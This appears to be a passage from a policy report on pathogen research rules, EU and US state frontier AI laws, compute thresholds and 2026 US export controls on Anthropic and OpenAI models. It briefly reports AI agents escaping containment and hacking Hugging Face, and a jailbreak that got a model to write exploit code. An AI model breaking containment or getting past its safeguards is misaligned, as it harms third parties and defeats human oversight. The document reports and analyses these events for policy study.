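Many virologists say that broad rules stop the research that protects people from pandemics. When health officials find a new mutation in a bird flu virus, an experiment may be the most direct way to learn whether it makes the virus more dangerous to people. Vaccine and drug developers may need a virus that grows well in the laboratory or infects mice, and they need to know how easily a germ can develop resistance to a new drug. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostics (ASM, 2025). A year later its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight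 of foreign collaboration*).

Advocates of strict control reply that very little of this research requires making a potential pandemic virus. Scientists can often study one part of a virus in a harmless carrier, or look for mutations that weaken it. Lists of dangerous mutations are also an uncertain guide for surveillance, because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. An escaped pandemic virus could kill people in countries that had no say in the experiment, whereas a failed drug trial harms the people who joined it. Better training reduces the risk of an escape but, as the CDC's accidents showed, cannot remove it.

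The two sides are closer than this suggests, since even Lipsitch worries about the wording. He told *Science* that the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The tuberculosis suspensions support the virologists on this point, because NIH paused the whole list even though the 2025 order already required "significant societal consequences". The similar phrase in the 2026 policy will protect routine research only if officials apply it. The biosecurity side has the better argument about the small number of experiments like those of 2011, where the possible loss is enormous and the benefit is hard to demonstrate.

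### Experiments, accidents or the pandemic

The experiments were the main reason control extended from laboratory safety to which studies could proceed. By February 2013, HHS had agreed to decide in advance whether certain H5N1 studies were worth their risk, more than a year before the accidents became public and almost seven years before COVID-19. No one had been hurt, but as with recombinant DNA, a demonstration of what scientists could now do was enough to start the change.

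The accidents led the government to go from reviewing experiments to halting their funding, and to cover three viruses instead of one. This rule didn't address the cause of the accidents, since all of them came from handling mistakes that a ban on ferret studies would not have prevented. The influence of the accidents also faded, and funding resumed in 2017 under a system that reviewed three projects in five years.

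Although the pandemic did not immediately change the rules and delayed the advisory board's work, it turned a specialists' argument into a national one, in which senators and a president wanted the research stopped. Without COVID-19, review could still have continued, but a general funding ban very probably would not have happened. The possibility of a laboratory accident was enough for the politicians who wanted to stop the research, so the ban didn't depend on settling where the virus came from.

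## AI laws: from lists of risky uses to duties for model developers, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the European Commission proposed to regulate AI systems according to their uses. The AI Act that the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024 also put duties on the developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how people used them. Lawmakers made this change in under three years, while they were still negotiating the act. American policy on dangerous germs took fifteen years to make a comparable move, from regulating how laboratories worked to regulating which experiments they could do. Three American states passed narrower AI laws after the EU did. Neither the AI Act nor the state laws require a developer to get permission before training a model.

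### The 2021 proposal

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the harm their intended use could do. It banned a few practices, such as public authorities scoring citizens on their general behaviour. It listed high-risk uses, including ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness and marking exams. Chatbot providers had to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine, and most other systems faced no new duties.

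The draft controlled the release of some programs as well as their use. Before selling a program for ranking job applicants, a company would have had to test it, document it and allow for human oversight. But these duties depended on the program's intended use, so they would not have applied to a program that ranked songs by the same method.

This worked badly for models with no particular purpose, such as a language model that can rank job applicants, write songs and answer medical questions. If the developer did not intend the model for a listed use, the duties would generally have fallen on the firm that built a hiring tool with it. That firm would have had to explain how the system had learned to rank people, which only the model's developer knew.

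### How general-purpose models entered the Act

Governments had noticed the gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU's member governments had discussed general-purpose AI in their drafts since late 2021, and the position they agreed in December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to it. ChatGPT made the question urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

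In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage to American rivals. The compromise reached that December kept the rules binding but reserved the stricter ones for the most capable models. The rules also applied to any foreign company that put a model on the European market.

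ChatGPT, like Boyer's 1973 talk on joining DNA, was a triggering event that involved no accident. It showed millions of people, including legislators, that one product could serve almost any use on the Commission's list. The negotiators already had text on general-purpose AI, so they could expand it instead of starting again.

### What the Act requires of model developers

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls *systemic risk*.

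A model belongs to this group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). This is a *compute threshold*, a number of training operations above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, which can be well before training ends. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests. The Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the group.

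Providers of these models have four further duties:

- to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- to report serious incidents;
- to protect the model and its computers against theft and attack.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

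The model duties were a late addition, but they began to apply in August 2025, a year before the original date for most of the high-risk rules, which were central to the 2021 plan. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on the listed high-risk uses until as late as December 2027.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test models itself, and order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

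### The 2023 American order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They also had to report the results of safety tests and how they protected the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them as well. Companies did not need approval to train a model, but officials would learn of large training runs before they finished.

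President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed it. The reporting duty had the same weakness as the gain-of-function policies. One president had created it alone, so the next could end it.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to go further in August 2024. Senate Bill (SB) 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to produce (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers would have had to test these models to make sure they did not harm people (Myrow, 2024). Before training one, they would also have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an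 unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

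Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 because he considered it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), a report by the trade association CCIA. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they would be used in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The first objection is an argument for regulating uses, but the second could equally support regulating more models.

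### Three state laws on transparency

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their report proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it. The Carnegie Endowment observed that state legislators also turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047.

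Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

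The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law defines catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

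SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the law and led to the removal of safety and liability provisions.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. In June 2025, the legislature passed a version that prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. In New York, a governor can sign the original bill while the legislature passes the agreed changes separately, as KPMG explains. These changes brought RAISE close to SB 53. They removed the ban on release. They also removed a requirement for outside audits, after months of negotiations with heavy industry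 influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and created an oversight office. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful".

Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own frameworks. The auditors may therefore find that a company kept its promises without judging whether the promises were good enough. The law firm Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their finances and leaves investors to decide whether to buy.

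The three laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little when the law requires one, and it gains if its competitors must do the same. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state rules on frontier AI. The government's own 2026 measures, including Executive Order 14409, take a different approach from the state laws, and members of Congress have also introduced bills.

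| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter model rules | 10<sup>25</sup> | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| 2023 US order | 10<sup>26</sup> | Tell the government about training and tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup>, and $100 million | Safety plan before training; no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
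| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | As California, with faster incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10<sup>26</sup> | As California, plus annual outside audits | Starts January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

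### What the state laws leave free

A developer in California, New York or Illinois may train a model of any size, by any method, for any purpose, without a licence, and no official has to review the model before release. The states do not set a level of risk at which training must stop. A company can set such a level in its own framework, and California can then penalise it for ignoring that level, but the company can also revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. These laws are upstream controls, but they regulate disclosure and place few limits on what a developer builds.

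John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends this choice in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws. He argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study by a team convened by the Carnegie Endowment, likewise describes SB 53 as valuable mainly for the evidence it can give later lawmakers. Casper and colleagues wanted the first AI rules to produce such evidence.

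But this approach depends on the government receiving the reports. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death or injury, so a company often doesn't have to report a serious warning sign that hurt nobody. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. The Carnegie team, which supports SB 53, also wants California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

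### Computing power as a control point

Lawmakers chose computing power because it is one of the few things about a model that a developer can estimate before training starts. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each *token*, or word fragment, in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

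Large training runs also need equipment that is hard to hide. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs around 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 30,000 chips take a little over three months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about ten days to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. Few organisations have that many chips in one place, and the companies that sell and house the chips know who their customers are.

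But the threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only an indirect measure of its abilities. Eight kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb however the owner obtained them, but a better training method produces the same ability from fewer operations. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train now could be matched with about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and little more than 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption similarly went out of date as computers became faster. Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold would eventually cover routine models and miss smaller ones with worrying abilities.

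In December 2026 Anthropic gave strong evidence for the second half of that warning. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). The total includes *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

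All three state laws define a frontier model by the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore not legally frontier models, although some were among the most capable in the world. The European threshold probably covers more of them, but it is unclear how many, because Anthropic said that many had used considerably less than 10<sup>26</sup> without giving a figure for each.

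According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for recommending the change despite this, although it already publishes much of what the rule would require.

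A lower compute threshold restores coverage only for a while, and it brings in more developers. A thousand chips can reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about ten months. The revenue test in the state laws would spare small firms the heaviest duties, even if their models were dangerous.

Anthropic proposes measuring ability directly, by combining tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to developing its successors. These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but a model cannot be tested until it has been built. Measures of early training can also mislead. Three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because later training had improved them.

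A compute threshold therefore works best as a first filter for identifying developers a regulator should question, as long as the regulator can also add models that fall below it. The European Commission has that power. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

In a forum post, backslashN worries that international agreements could not rely on monitoring big computing clusters if frontier models no longer need them. The figures do not establish this, because they describe only the training of individual models. A leading company also uses chips for thousands of experiments and for serving its customers, and McCandlish said that computing power remains an important foundation of AI research. Chips are therefore still a plausible control point for a whole research programme, even though the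 size of a training run has become a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

### Uses, models or companies

Most American AI legislation still deals with uses. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that 2025 bills typically addressed one or two kinds of harm. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) favors applying existing law in each industry by default. A banking regulator already knows what unfair lending looks like and can punish it whether the lender used a frontier model, a small model or a spreadsheet. Lawmakers also avoid definitions that may prove unreliable. Lorica asks whether a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would cover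 an engineer who uses a coding agent to clean up training code.

Rules on use do little, though, when a model causes harm from the developer's own computers before it has any customers. The agents that hacked Hugging Face had broken out of containment, so there was no user for a rule to deter. A business that builds on a model also cannot see how the developer trained it, which was the problem with the Commission's 2021 draft.

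Rules on models put the duty on developers, who have that knowledge. One developer can test for a dangerous ability once, before thousands of businesses build products on the model. Deciding which models to cover is difficult. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. A model is also less fixed than a medicine, because other people can retrain it, connect it to new tools or give it more time to work on a problem.

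Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating companies, much as financial supervisors watch a whole bank instead of approving each loan. Their rules would apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. A supervisor could then examine how the company protects its weights, uses unreleased models and responds to warnings, none of which is specific to one product. But the rules wouldn't cover a small company with an efficient method or a thief with a copy of the weights, and a large company would face oversight even for research that endangers nobody.

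The state laws mix the last two approaches. A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its duties then depend on its revenue. But its release and incident reports cover only models above the threshold, so Anthropic can be a regulated company even if most of its new models are exempt from these reports. Extending both reporting duties to every highly capable model that a covered company develops would close much of this gap without adding any small firms. Rules on use would still deal with fraud, discrimination and unsafe products.

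## United States control over access to frontier models in 2026

California, New York and Illinois let developers release frontier models without asking permission. The Trump administration opposed such state laws, and in December 2025 the president told officials to list the ones that burdened the industry too much, as Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Six months later his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models.

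### The hacking ability of Mythos

Anthropic announced the model Mythos in April 2026. According to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, it was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let an attacker break in, and exposed tens of thousands of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the later version, Mythos 5, finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

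A hospital can use a model like Anthropic's Mythos to find and repair flaws in its own network, and a criminal can use it to break in. Hacking was already a federal crime, but a prosecutor cannot undo a break-in and may never bring a hacker who works abroad to trial. Defenders therefore needed the model before attackers had it, and Anthropic at first gave it only to a selected group of users.

Officials had recently dismissed such dangers. According to Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional, a draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, argues that progress in AI changed the administration's mind more than anyone's warnings did. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a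 De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, also traces the government's response to Mythos. Like ChatGPT in Europe, Mythos was a triggering event that involved no accident.

### The order cancelled on 21 May

On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some guests were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead.

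The leaked draft asked agencies only to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could let the government examine a model in a 90-day window before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported it but acknowledged that a company that took part would ship later than one that refused, and that reviewers might not keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. They also predicted that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise its response to an AI cyber threat and overreach.

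The administration was divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed. Former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to go further and make testing compulsory. On 2 June, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony, Trump signed a version with a 30-day window.

### Executive Order 14409

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns defence against hackers. It required agencies to strengthen their own networks, set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. It also directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who hack with AI, which is clearly a rule about use.

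Its third section deals with new models. Officials had 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The NSA tests how well models can hack, using a classified benchmark, and its director decides which ones are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing would qualify.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
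4. The government helps to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

Under the order, partners get access after the government and before the public, and the order sets no limit on how long their head start can last. News reports nevertheless often described the 30 days as a wait before public release.

A hacking benchmark measures the danger more directly than the compute thresholds in the state laws, and developers cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. But outsiders cannot easily check a secret test, and a developer may not know beforehand whether a model will cross the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

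The section ends by stating that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress calls what the government did next a stark contradiction of this clause. Legally, the contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the clause says only that this section creates no licensing power. The order's general provisions preserve the authority that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's authority under export law.

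### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests that got past Fable's safeguards (a *jailbreak*). The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

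The administration says Amazon raised the alarm and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to voluntarily take Fable off the market.

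Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the launch. It was an *is-informed letter*, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

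Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter did not explain why either applied to these models, but it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in the News Times (2026).

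The licence requirement covered all foreign nationals worldwide. Under the deemed-export rule, that included foreigners living in the United States, among them some Anthropic staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and many requests came through other companies' software without identifying the person using it. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

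Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The company argued that this standard would stop all frontier developers from releasing anything, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. Anthropic had supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

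Anthropic later reported that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable was switched off. A cautious official could still have feared that a small gap in the safeguards would lead someone to a larger one, which would give the public the full hacking ability of Mythos. Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably find such a jailbreak eventually.

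The government has not published evidence that would settle the question. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for the technical analysis. But Anthropic reported that CAISI's testers had found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them. Ball adds that CAISI's staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of this period. On the public evidence, the letter went further than the jailbreak justified.

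### Partial release and withdrawal

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Allowing access to Mythos 5 but not Fable made some sense if the aim was to help defenders first, since the listed organisations ran or protected critical infrastructure and Fable was for the general public.

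On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for the tests, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. These broader promises probably mattered at least as much as the repair, which concerned one technique that the company considered minor. Anthropic also had business reasons to settle, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would not have liked the risk of another shutdown.

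Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but it cannot fully explain the restrictions, because officials soon restricted OpenAI too.

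### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and planned an open launch. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI instead released the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder quotes a memo from OpenAI's Sam Altman telling staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

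OpenAI had judged that the model was better at helping people find and repair vulnerabilities than at carrying out whole attacks. The company objected that the process kept the best tools from defenders and others, and said it should not become the long-term default. But it complied, calling this the fastest route to a wide release. The government gave its approval on 8 July.

OpenAI did not receive a letter like the one Anthropic received and was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

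### The unpublished framework

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through the text the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Forlini (2026) wrote that only companies that might take part would learn the details.

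The NSA's benchmark and threshold are classified, but Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not, so secrecy law does not explain why the White House withheld it. Officials could keep the test questions secret to stop developers from training models to pass them, and still publish who must be tested, how long a review may take and who decides. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and that it was unclear which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

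Most of what is known about Trump's AI framework comes from leaks. According to *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirms that the framework excludes *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download.

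The exemption for open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds, even though these models were still less capable than the best closed ones. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours because it ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a review before release matters more for these models than for closed ones. But many open-weight models come from Chinese developers that would have ignored an American review, and reviewing only the American ones would have put their developers at a disadvantage.

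On 30 September six developers signed a further pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. It calls for internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would work as an involuntary licensing system, and by late June he thought he had been proved right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He predicted that without a standard, officials would refuse every general release, and that each week of delay would be expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

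Ball's prediction was too pessimistic, since officials cleared Fable and GPT-5.6 for general release within two weeks of his essay. But they published no standard, so his complaint about the lack of one still holds. He proposed that private auditors licensed by the government check developers' own safety plans. He presented the proposal as his own, though he was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome.

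Conner, who comes from the political left, reaches a similar conclusion. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He worries that officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a company while a competitor goes ahead, and that nobody outside would know. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

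The administration maintains that the programme is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the order stops short of formal licensing, and CSIS also considers it light-touch. Both are right about the order, but Ball and Conner are mostly describing what officials did alongside it. Gao reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, uses the phrase "soft compliance", which falls between the two views. She says a company cannot really refuse once the White House has decided that its model is a security risk.

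If licensing means forbidding an activity until an authority permits it, only the letter of 12 June counts as licensing, and it covered two models for 18 days. The GPT-5.6 release was a voluntary review backed by a threat. In one respect, this gives companies less protection than a licensing law would. Even the 1938 drug law specified what manufacturers had to show and let them sell after 60 days if the regulator did not object, whereas OpenAI had no published test to pass and no deadline to rely on.

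### Legal doubts

The administration's threat depends partly on whether the June letter was lawful. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler replied at the July hearing that is-informed letters do not need the same review by other agencies as licence applications. That may be true under the military intelligence rule, but it does not clearly answer whether the department met the Act's requirements.

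The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick used it to bar every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the model stays on the company's computers and the customer receives only its answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have granted the power that Lutnick's letter relied on. The government had previously tried to control model weights, but never access to a model as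 a service.

A broader licensing system would face further obstacles. A second article in Just Security argues that the president could not require permits for new models without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. Developers might also claim that requiring a licence to publish a model is a prior restraint on speech, as Daniel Bernstein did over his encryption program.

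Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June letter. The letter's withdrawal may have made the case moot, much as the relaxed encryption rules ended Bernstein's case. That would benefit the government, which could still threaten to use a power that no court had ruled on. A developer that expected to win in court might still comply, because a lawsuit can easily last longer than the few months in which a new model earns most of its revenue.

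### Chips, training, release and access

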